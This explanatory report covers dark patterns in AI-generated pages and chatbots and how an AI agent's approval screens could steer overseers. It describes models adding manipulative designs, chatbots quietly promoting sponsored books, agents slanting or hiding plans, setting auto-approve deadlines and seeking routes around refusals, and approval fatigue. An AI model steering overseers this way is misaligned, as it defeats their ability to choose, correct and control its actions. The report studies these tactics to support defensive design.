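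The type of component affected how often dark patterns appeared more than the model or the instructions did. All 72 banners advertising deals had a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of the cancellation forms, compared with 5.6% of the search panels. Some cancellation forms let members pause but not cancel. The newspaper should therefore be most careful with its sign-up and cancellation pages.

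The overall rate includes some minor faults. About a fifth of the individual patterns were colours meant to encourage action, such as a bright red button, and colour had little effect in the cookie-banner experiment that showed every option plainly. Another tenth involved missing information, often a privacy policy that a developer might have put elsewhere on the site. The designers also relied on the models' explanations of when a component would appear and what users could do with it. These explanations helped them identify sign-up boxes that would block a shopper, but a developer may use the code differently.

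Both studies tested older models, so their rates may be too high or too low for a page written today. Neither tested a coding agent that builds a whole site, tries it out and revises it. The newspaper can run a small version of the experiment on the system it uses, asking for the same cancellation page 20 times with a sales goal and 20 times without one. Even if none of the 20 pages in a group has a dark pattern, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so the newspaper would still need to check the page it publishes.

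### Imitation or pursuit of the goal

The usual explanation for why language models put dark patterns in web pages is that they imitate the pages they learned from, and many shops use countdown timers, pre-ticked boxes and buttons that shame people for refusing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Fast Company Middle East that if ChatGPT builds unethical websites, it's because it was trained on data from unethical websites.

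Alternatively, the model may choose whatever it has learned will achieve the stated goal. A request for more sales then makes dark patterns more likely, because some of them do raise sales. ChatGPT's replies in the shoe-shop study fit this explanation. They called urgency and scarcity "psychological triggers" and included what each was supposed to achieve. But ChatGPT could also have copied those descriptions from marketing advice.

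The component study doesn't settle the question either. More than half of the components had a dark pattern even without a business goal, which suggests imitation, but the instructions required each component to closely resemble a real shop. Adding business goals raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points. This suggests that the models used dark patterns to pursue those goals, but phrases like "maximize conversion rate" may instead lead a model to imitate more aggressive pages.

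Chen and colleagues also compared the patterns in the models' components with those Mathur and colleagues had found on human-made shopping sites. Visual and informational steering made up 63.2% of the patterns in the components and 5.6% of those on the sites. The methods may explain some of this difference, because Mathur and colleagues' text-based search would have missed much of what the designers labelled by eye. If the difference is real, it would be evidence against the idea that the models simply copy human-made sites.

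A better test would use a goal that common dark patterns make harder to reach. The newspaper could tell the model that every unwanted subscription costs the paper $50 in refunds and complaints, then ask for the most profitable page. A model that was only imitating existing pages would still tend to preselect the annual plan, while one pursuing profit would stop. The newspaper could also supply test results showing that a layout rarely seen on real sites sells more subscriptions. A model that adopted this layout only when it had a sales goal would be doing more than copying familiar pages.

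If the model is imitating existing pages, giving it a fair page to copy should help. If it is pursuing sales, the newspaper needs to change the goal, for example by counting only subscribers who are still reading after three months. A more capable model pursuing sales might also steer readers more effectively, using designs that no catalogue of dark patterns includes.

### Steering in conversation

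Even without buttons, a chatbot can steer users by what it recommends, what it leaves out and how it treats them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that training can produce manipulative replies that nobody designed, and that a conversation shapes the user's trust turn by turn.

In the best-known test, *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts intended to elicit six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave these to 14 models and had three other language models grade each of the 9,240 replies. The headline result, that 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, matches the grades from GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32%.

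| Category | What the graders looked for | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Could every statement be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 15% | Yes |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 49% | Yes |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% | 49% | Sometimes |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or harmful content | 55% | 56% | Sometimes |
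| Anthropomorphization | Claiming or implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 18% | Rarely |
| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 4% | No |

Brand bias is closest to the designs on the newspaper's page. A chatbot asked about the best AI models can describe its own maker's product first and at length without saying anything false. This combines an order effect with a selective option set. User retention can also be truthful, as when a chatbot tells a lonely person that it is available every day. Harmful generation is different, because a chatbot that writes an essay promoting starvation diets at a user's request needn't be steering her.

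Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. They agreed almost perfectly with the model graders on harmful generation but much less on sneaking and brand bias. The published agreement rates imply that the people flagged roughly 35% of the replies they checked, so GPT-4o probably flagged too many replies as dark patterns. Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini grader was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models.

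DarkBench's prompts were designed to provoke these behaviours, so neither 35% nor 48% is the rate in ordinary conversation. In many of the user-retention prompts, for example, the user asks the model to be their friend. DarkBench also leaves out preselection, confirmshaming and difficult cancellation, so its results can't be combined with those for generated pages.

Later work measures how conversations with a chatbot affect people. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, ImpactBench, which extends testing from single outputs to human outcomes by simulating longer adversarial conversations. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used five of the DarkBench behaviours at scripted points. A separate program monitored the conversation, and in some groups it warned people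 when it detected a dark pattern.

Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. Immediate warnings reduced this to 53.7%. With warnings that also required a written response, participants followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly help. 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the ranking of the warnings is uncertain, but the low flagging rate suggests that a company can't rely on user complaints to find these behaviours.

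### Instructions to the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to use dark patterns. Chen and colleagues tested this with two models and six types of component, comparing the results of three new instructions with their two existing sets of results.

| Instruction | Components with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Seven usability rules | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
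| Six rules defining such designs | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values | 38.9% |

The differences were not statistically significant overall. With 72 components in each row, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from the values-based rules is about −1 to 31 percentage points. The whole gain came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the number of components with a dark pattern fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while the number for DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17.

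Even under the best instruction, more than a third of the components had a dark pattern. The values-based rules included some concrete requirements, such as disclosing what data the site collects, which may be why they worked better than a general warning. The newspaper could go further and specify the layout, with all three plans on the first screen, nothing preselected, and a one-click cancel button. The model then has fewer decisions to make, and a reviewer can check the result against each requirement.

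Asking a model to remove dark patterns from a finished page is not reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, told to make parts of websites less manipulative, removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones. A repaired page therefore needs the same check as the original.

### Automatic checks and their errors

Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, reports that a detector that examines a page's layout and wording finds 88% of real dark patterns (its recall) and that 91% of its alarms are correct (its precision). These figures come from a single-author student preprint and need independent confirmation. The recall figure also doesn't quite fit the paper's error analysis, which gives a miss rate of about 9% where a recall of 88% implies 12%.

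Even if the figures are right, the detector would do worse on most real collections of pages. Half of the 2,100 test pages had dark patterns. If a company had 1,000 pages and 100 of them had dark patterns, the detector would find 88 of those. It wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean test pages, so it would also wrongly flag about 78 of the company's 900 clean pages. Its precision would fall from 91% to about 53%, and someone would have to look at 166 pages to find the 88 with dark patterns.

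The errors are also systematic. Pandey says the detector flags some legitimate cookie banners and pop-ups as dark patterns, and misses dark patterns that are purely graphical or several clicks into a site, where obstacles to cancelling are often found. Its test for obstruction looks for more than three extra clicks, so that test wouldn't flag the newspaper's cookie banner, which took one click to accept and four to refuse.

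A checker that moves through the site could find some of what a page scanner misses. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tests an AI agent that goes through the steps of asking data brokers for one's personal data, and compares its findings with human labels for 100 brokers. But human labels are fallible. The designers in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed a great deal at first and reached good agreement only after writing more detailed rules.

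The newspaper can catch many faults with an ordinary script, without a program that recognises dark patterns in general. The script can open the generated page, list every preselected box, compare button sizes, and count the clicks needed to join and to cancel. It can also confirm that the free edition is still on the page, if someone has given it the full list of plans. A person still has to judge whether a sentence will mislead readers, or whether a plan is there only as a decoy.

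## When an AI agent sets out choices for its overseers

The newspaper can check a generated web page before any reader sees it. It is harder to check messages from an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision. The agent stops partway through and asks an overseer, the person who reviews its proposals, to approve the next step, and often nobody else reads that message.

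An agent that never makes a false claim still chooses which plans to mention and which to put first. Depending on the software, it may also choose what happens if the overseer doesn't answer and how much work it takes to refuse. The overseer is in much the same position as the charity director reading her events manager's list.

### One migration, two approval screens

The newspaper has to move its subscriber records to a new database, because the supplier will stop supporting the old one in 60 days. An AI agent works out three ways to do it and describes them accurately to the engineer in charge.

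| Plan | Cost | Duration | Interruption for readers | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch everything in one weekend | $2,000 | 2 days | 6 hours | A day |
| Move subscribers in batches | $5,000 | 3 weeks | 10 minutes each | An hour |
| Run both databases side by side | $9,000 | 5 weeks | None | 5 minutes |

The first version of the approval screen shows this table, with a "Choose" button beside each plan and a fourth button for "None of these". Nothing happens until she answers.

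The second version opens with the weekend switch and a large "Approve" button. It puts the same descriptions of the other two plans behind a link labelled "Other approaches". If the engineer hasn't answered by 6 p.m., the agent starts the weekend switch. To reject this plan, she has to type a reason and wait 40 minutes for a new proposal.

Every statement on both screens is true. But an engineer who would have picked the side-by-side plan on the first screen may end up with the weekend switch on the second, because she doesn't open the link, is in a meeting at six, or doesn't have 40 minutes to spare. If the agent also removed the link, she would have to choose between the weekend switch and an unsupported database, just as the voters had to choose between the agenda setter's budget and something worse.

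The first screen isn't neutral either. It lists the plans by cost, which puts the weekend switch first, but listing them by how long they take to undo would put it last. The second screen may be reasonable. If the database is small and the engineer has asked the agent not to bother her with details, a good human assistant might send her much the same message. The screen alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is steering her, or why.

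### Where a slant could come from

The agent may simply be copying layouts it has seen. The shop components in Chen and colleagues' study often had dark patterns even when the model had no business goal. Existing approval screens aren't good examples to copy. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line, which gives the overseer very little to judge.

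Copying can also affect which plans an agent shortlists. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares people's own choices, such as picks from 150 films, with choices that AI agents made for them. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied. An agent that favours no one's interests might still shortlist the most common migration plans and drop an unusual one that suits the newspaper better.

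Training could also teach an agent to slant the choices it presents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes treating a user's pick among the agent's options as a signal of what the user prefers. Suppose engineers approve the agent's favoured plan 60% of the time on one kind of screen and 80% on another. Training that rewards approval will then favour the second kind, whether or not the engineers get better plans. A company that always keeps the winner of its A/B tests can acquire dark patterns the same way. Rewarding completed tasks could have a similar effect, because an overseer's refusal delays or ends the task.

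The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training rewards agents for progress towards finishing a task and rarely penalises unsafe shortcuts. In one of its tests, two agents that were using a website, rather than writing an approval screen, noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information, left it ticked and carried on.

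Finally, the agent may favour the weekend switch because it serves a goal that the engineer doesn't share. The developer might have supplied the goal, perhaps because it earns a commission on one database, or the agent might in principle have acquired it in training without anyone intending it. There is evidence that models will slant a choice to serve a goal someone gives them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that models described all books similarly until the researchers told them to promote some. They then gave the other books shorter and less enthusiastic descriptions. This isn't evidence that an agent has ever acquired such a goal by itself and arranged an overseer's options to serve it.

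In many products the developer designs the buttons and decides what happens if no one responds, so the agent controls only the plans and their descriptions. In those cases, the engineer should raise the 6 p.m. deadline with the developer.

The newspaper could test these explanations by changing the agent's instructions and seeing which plan it then favours. If the agent was only copying, a fair template should remove most of the slant, as with generated web pages. The newspaper could then tell the agent that this engineer nearly always approves slow, reversible plans. An agent trained to win approval should start to favour the side-by-side plan, while one with a stake in the weekend switch should keep promoting the switch. A developer could also compare the model before and after training that rewards approval.

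An agent may also favour the weekend switch because it is the best plan, so the tests need cases where independent engineers have already agreed that another plan is better.

### People supervising an agent on a website

Tang and colleagues studied how agents and their overseers respond to dark patterns made by someone else. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and set tasks on them for six agents that operate web pages by clicking and typing. All six avoided the designs based on shame, urgency or popularity, but seldom because they had recognised them. An agent that picks the first item at a reasonable price will ignore a countdown timer without noticing that it is manipulative. On the page with a pre-ticked box, all four agents built on general-purpose models left it ticked, while the two made for computer use stopped to ask the user.

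The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed with the agent.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
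| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Tang and colleagues write that people overseeing the agent were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the result for any single task is uncertain. Some of the improvement came from the agent, since Operator was one of the two agents that stopped to ask about the pre-ticked box, and some came from people ending the task when the agent did something unexpected.

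The participants' accounts are more relevant to approval screens. Several had looked only at the item the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People reported no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Operator's choice narrowed what they considered, even though it wasn't meant to steer them. The agents are now old, but overseers of a better agent wouldn't necessarily look at the alternatives.

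### How often overseers say yes

An overseer who reads every request carefully is harder to steer than one who clicks through them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people using its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

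Overseers who approve most requests aren't necessarily careless, and neither are doctors who rarely override a preset. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so the results need independent confirmation. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but it looks for dangerous actions and wouldn't alert the engineer to a better migration plan.

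Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presented for approval. This figure is more relevant to the migration, and it counts against assuming that the engineer will approve whatever she sees. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because rejecting a plan may be a normal way of asking for changes. Someone can also reject a plan for its faults without realising that the agent left out a better one.

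Developers also differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so their attention depends partly on how much seems to be at stake, which an agent's description can affect.

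Even an overseer who reads a request carefully may lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of them the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information. A request to run a named script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

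### The same actions under different approval systems

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether the way an agent asks for permission changes what overseers let it do. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, but three groups each used a different approval system.

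| Approval system | Share of the seven extra actions carried out |
|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 40% |
| A model approves eight actions and passes ten to the participant, including all seven extra ones | 46% |
| The participant first sets rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action | 60% |

The third system was meant to give people more control, but it let through more extra actions than the others. Participants set 81% of their rules to "ask" and approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

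This is unusually direct evidence that the design of an approval process can change what overseers accept, even when nothing they are told is false. It doesn't show which feature was responsible, because the systems differed in several ways. Yan also recruited some participants only for the third group, after the random assignment had finished. Actions outside the task can also be welcome. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

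### When there is too much to review

Overseers may also have less time for each decision as agents do more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review.

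By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

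He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, although that measure misses faults nobody has found. Reviewers also didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, so the problem seems to have been the volume of work.

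These reviewers judged finished code rather than choosing between plans. But a doubled workload would probably make the engineer less likely to open the "Other approaches" link, and it would make the 40-minute wait a greater burden.

### Experiments on AI-arranged choices

Salvi and colleagues measured how much an AI assistant can shift people's choices through order and emphasis. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

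| How the books were presented | People who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search results with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Order alone had a small effect. The chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised the rate by about 7 percentage points over chance, which was not significantly different from the search page's result. Telling the chatbot to promote the books had a much larger effect, and the labels didn't significantly reduce it. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias.

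The models rarely invented facts. They mostly praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader, and gave the other books warnings or flat descriptions. Playing down the alternatives was more strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book than praise was, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics at random. On the migration screen, the agent could write two paragraphs praising the weekend switch and one line about the side-by-side plan, mentioning only that it takes five weeks and costs the most, and every statement could be true.

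The models in the experiment embellished freely and made up a few claims, so it isn't a pure test of truthful steering. It also doesn't show that people ended up with books they didn't want. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that people in the different groups were about equally willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied a task closer to an overseer's, in which people judge an AI agent's data analysis. Such an agent has to make many choices that its instructions don't settle. In an experiment with 48 people, participants rarely thought about the alternatives the agent hadn't chosen. When the researchers displayed some of those alternatives, participants were less likely to rely on the agent's result uncritically.

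Studies of deceptive agents provide evidence about trust in a dishonest adviser, but little about whether an honest layout can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a finding by Li and co-authors that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the agents advised people choosing among four options and had a hidden incentive to push one of the harmful ones. If people follow such an agent, we can't tell how much the arrangement of the options contributed.

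### What a ban on lying leaves open

Suppose the developer successfully trains the agent never to make a false claim. The link, the large button, the deadline and the 40-minute wait can all remain. If overseers respond to them as other people do, the engineer's approval may reflect how the choice was presented more than her own view of the plans. If so, a company that relies on approvals as a safeguard is less protected than it would appear from its records.

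A rule that also banned misleading true statements would help somewhat, but a deadline the agent announces openly is hard to call dishonest.

Defenders of such an agent can reply, like the events manager, that the engineer wants it to choose which plans to show her. One of Tang and colleagues' participants did ask for the agent's top three choices. But an engineer who asks for the three best plans means the best by her criteria, not the three she is most likely to approve. Her wanting a short list also doesn't explain why refusing should take 40 minutes.

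The engineer can also ask questions, which a shopper looking at a web page usually can't. If she asks which plan is easiest to undo, an honest agent has to name the side-by-side plan, so the ban on lying makes its answers useful. But she has to think of asking, and the participants in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment rarely thought about alternatives unprompted. Like the events manager, an agent that never looked for a better plan can also truthfully say that it knows of none.

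The agent's questions can also influence the choice. Asking "How much can you spend?" draws attention to the weekend switch, while asking "How quickly must you be able to undo it?" draws attention to the side-by-side plan. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this kind of influence in shopping agents, but only with synthetic data and no human participants.

A third reply is that approval screens leave records. If the agent put the quickest plan first in 190 of 200 migrations, someone can find that out and ask why. This is harder with a human assistant who makes suggestions in conversation. The records are less useful if they omit plans the agent considered and dropped. Someone also has to read them, preferably before the newspaper starts a migration that would take a day to undo.

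These replies are most convincing for a rare, important decision like the migration, where the engineer has time to ask questions and a colleague can check the record. They are much less convincing for a small request that comes after many others the same day.

### From shoppers to overseers

The claim that layout steers overseers as it steers shoppers is an inference, because most of the evidence on order, defaults and friction comes from people who were shopping, voting, saving or prescribing. Yan's participants did supervise an agent, but they weren't professionals and the day was simulated. Anthropic's testers were shown a dangerous command rather than a slanted choice between acceptable plans. None of these studies had professional overseers choose between an agent's plans while only the layout changed.

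The engineer may be harder to steer than a shopper because she knows about databases and will have to explain any failure to her manager. But expertise didn't stop preset quantities from influencing doctors' prescriptions. She is also at a disadvantage that a shopper isn't, because the agent has researched the plans and she hasn't, and she may have no other source of options.

The inference is stronger for some parts of the screen than for others. If the agent leaves out the side-by-side plan and she doesn't know about it, she can't choose it, however expert or careful she is. If silence means approval and she is away at six, the migration starts. Neither effect depends on how shoppers behave. Order and emphasis matter only if they change what she reads or how she weighs it, so their effect on professional overseers could be anywhere from negligible to large.

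## Building and testing an approval screen

The newspaper can remove much of the slant from its migration screen by setting rules for what the screen shows, when it appears and what each answer does. It should then test the screen on its own engineers.

### Fixing the layout

Someone at the newspaper should design a template that the agent only fills in. For the migration, each plan would get a row with columns for cost, duration, interruption and time to undo, plus a comment of up to 50 words. The agent then can't enlarge a button, hide two plans behind a link or set a 6 p.m. deadline. The designer shouldn't profit from particular approvals, which rules out a developer who earns a commission on one of the databases.

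A template takes time to design and won't suit every decision. The engineer may care about a supplier's reputation, which the template has no column for. A field for other remarks would help, but it would also give the agent more room to argue for its favourite.

Even with a fixed layout, an agent can steer the choice through wording and timing. It can truthfully describe running the databases side by side as "no interruption for readers" or as "the slowest and most expensive plan". It can also send its request at 5:55 on a Friday evening, or after thirty routine ones. Equal word limits reduce steering through wording, and holding non-urgent requests until a set hour reduces steering through timing.

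The agent can slant the numbers too, since it estimates how long the interruption will last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review works only if the person "can independently see into the loop". The engineer should therefore be able to check the price with the supplier and the length of the interruption with a trial run.

The software must also carry out the plan she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which an agent's action differs from the one the user approved. The software would prevent the simplest cases if it tied each approval to an exact version of the plan and cancelled the approval when the plan changed.

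### Asking for the rule and the best rejected plan

Like the charity director's events manager, the agent should state how it chose the plans and which rejected plan came closest. It might say that it included every plan that costs under $10,000 and finishes within 60 days, and that the best plan it rejected would take 65 days. The engineer could then ask the old supplier for another week of support.

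This gives her more to read, and it doesn't help if the agent never looked for a better plan. A second list from another source may include one, but two AI agents that learned from similar material may overlook the same plan. Suppose each agent misses the best plan in 20 of 100 cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it in about 4 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If 15 of each agent's 20 misses come from the same gap in their training, both miss it in at least 15.

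For an important decision, the second list should come from a different kind of source, such as an engineer at another company who hasn't seen the agent's plans. That costs more than running another agent, and engineers also have blind spots in common.

### Randomising the order

The approval software should shuffle the plans for each request, because the top one may get extra attention. It should record the order and keep it the same if the engineer reloads the page. The agent should record its preferred plan before the shuffle, so that the newspaper can later check whether position helped that plan.

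Shuffling the plans inconveniences an engineer who handles many requests, because the cheapest plan is no longer in the same place every time. It also achieves little if the agent writes "strongly recommended" beside one of them. If the newspaper wants a recommendation, it can show it after the engineer has made a provisional choice.

### Letting silence mean no action

If the engineer doesn't answer, the agent should wait. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents on major platforms already pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

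If nobody answers for 60 days, the newspaper's database will be unsupported. The screen should show the date support ends, and the software should pass an unanswered request to a named colleague after a day or two. The newspaper can also agree beforehand on a reversible step that the agent may take alone in an emergency, such as taking a server offline during a data leak.

A refusal doesn't always stop an agent. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after someone denies a permission request. An agent that is refused the weekend switch might instead move all the subscribers in a single batch. The refusal should therefore block the result, in this case moving the records, until the engineer approves another plan. The agent also shouldn't repeat a request unless something relevant has changed, because people may eventually approve it just because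 they are tired of refusing.

### Making refusal as easy as approval

Approving and refusing should each take one click, on buttons of the same size. The agent needs the engineer's reason for refusing, but the software can prompt her for it after the refusal takes effect. The 40-minute wait for another proposal is harder to remove, because the agent would have to prepare every plan fully before asking, which wastes computing time on plans nobody chooses.

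The newspaper could also make approving as laborious as refusing by requiring a written reason for approvals. But if the engineer has to do this twenty times a day, she may start typing "fine" instead of a real reason.

### Asking only about decisions that matter

Each of these steps gives the engineer more to read, so the newspaper should keep the full screen for decisions that are costly or hard to undo. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because a reviewer on her three-hundredth routine request is inclined to click "Approve".

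In Anthropic's test, testers refused 17% of dangerous actions early on and 5% later. Based roughly on those rates, a filter that kept the engineer at 17% could let through up to about 70% of dangerous actions without asking her, and she would still stop as many as if she reviewed them all while tired. But a 17% refusal rate is poor protection, so the software should block the most dangerous actions outright.

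Showing people fewer approval requests doesn't guarantee that they will review each one more carefully. In Yan's experiment, the people who set rules in advance got fewer requests about actions outside the task than the other groups did, but they personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

The newspaper, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The proposed European rules for shopping agents would similarly let consumers set a price above which they must confirm. A limit should apply to the total, or an agent could avoid a $1,000 threshold by splitting a $5,000 purchase into six smaller ones. The software also shouldn't stop requiring approval because the engineer has always given it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust.

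An attacker might also try to tire her out. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A sudden flood of requests is therefore a reason to pause the agent.

### Telling people about the steering

It would take less work to leave the screen alone and warn the engineer that its layout may influence her. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of warning using defaults on a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care. The form had preselected answers for five treatments, favouring either comfort or a longer life. Some people learned about the defaults before filling it in, and others learned afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing preselected.

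| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort when it was the default | Chose comfort when prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the choice shown here | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before the choice shown here | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After a first choice, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without eliminating it. The last row is more worrying for an approval screen, because about two-thirds of the gap remained after people knew about the default and started again on a blank form. The newspaper should therefore avoid preselecting a plan. The participants were highly educated. Most already had a firm view about their overall goal for care, and the defaults had no effect on that goal.

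In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave students €10 of real money and let them donate some of it to climate protection. Students donated €1.82 on average when nothing was preselected and €2.95 when the default was €8. Those who were also told that the default might influence them donated €3.04. Each of the two default groups had about 165 students, so the experiment could have failed to detect a reduction of up to about half of the default's effect due to the warning.

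Disclosure may win trust that the design doesn't deserve. The American Marketing Association's *managing defaults* describes research where people considered a default more ethical, and were more willing to deal with whoever set it, if they learned the reason for it before choosing rather than after. This was true even when the reason was the setter's own profit, and learning it earlier didn't change what people chose. *Transparent by choice* reports that proactive disclosure increased compliance with digital defaults.

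Recognising a dark pattern doesn't necessarily help people resist it either. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 British adults and found that they generally knew online designs could influence them, but this awareness didn't equip them to resist. Participants reported how likely they were to be influenced, and the researchers didn't observe their behaviour. *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, reports that people who recognised more patterns considered themselves less likely to be influenced. They may have been better at resisting, or only more confident.

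### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) varied when people saw advice from a simulated AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click to request the advice.

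When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to choose, wait or click. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the second group. People without any AI advice found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the added steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

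Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the delays did not significantly change accuracy. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, which is a problem if engineers can switch to a more convenient tool. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy thinking hard.

In the August 2026 AI Watchdog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, immediate warnings made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot. The experiment also compared these warnings with briefings given beforehand.

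| Protection | Steered recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no protection. In one task, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. The warned group didn't flag significantly more manipulative messages, so a warning can change a choice even if the person doesn't identify what was wrong. Conversely, people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them.

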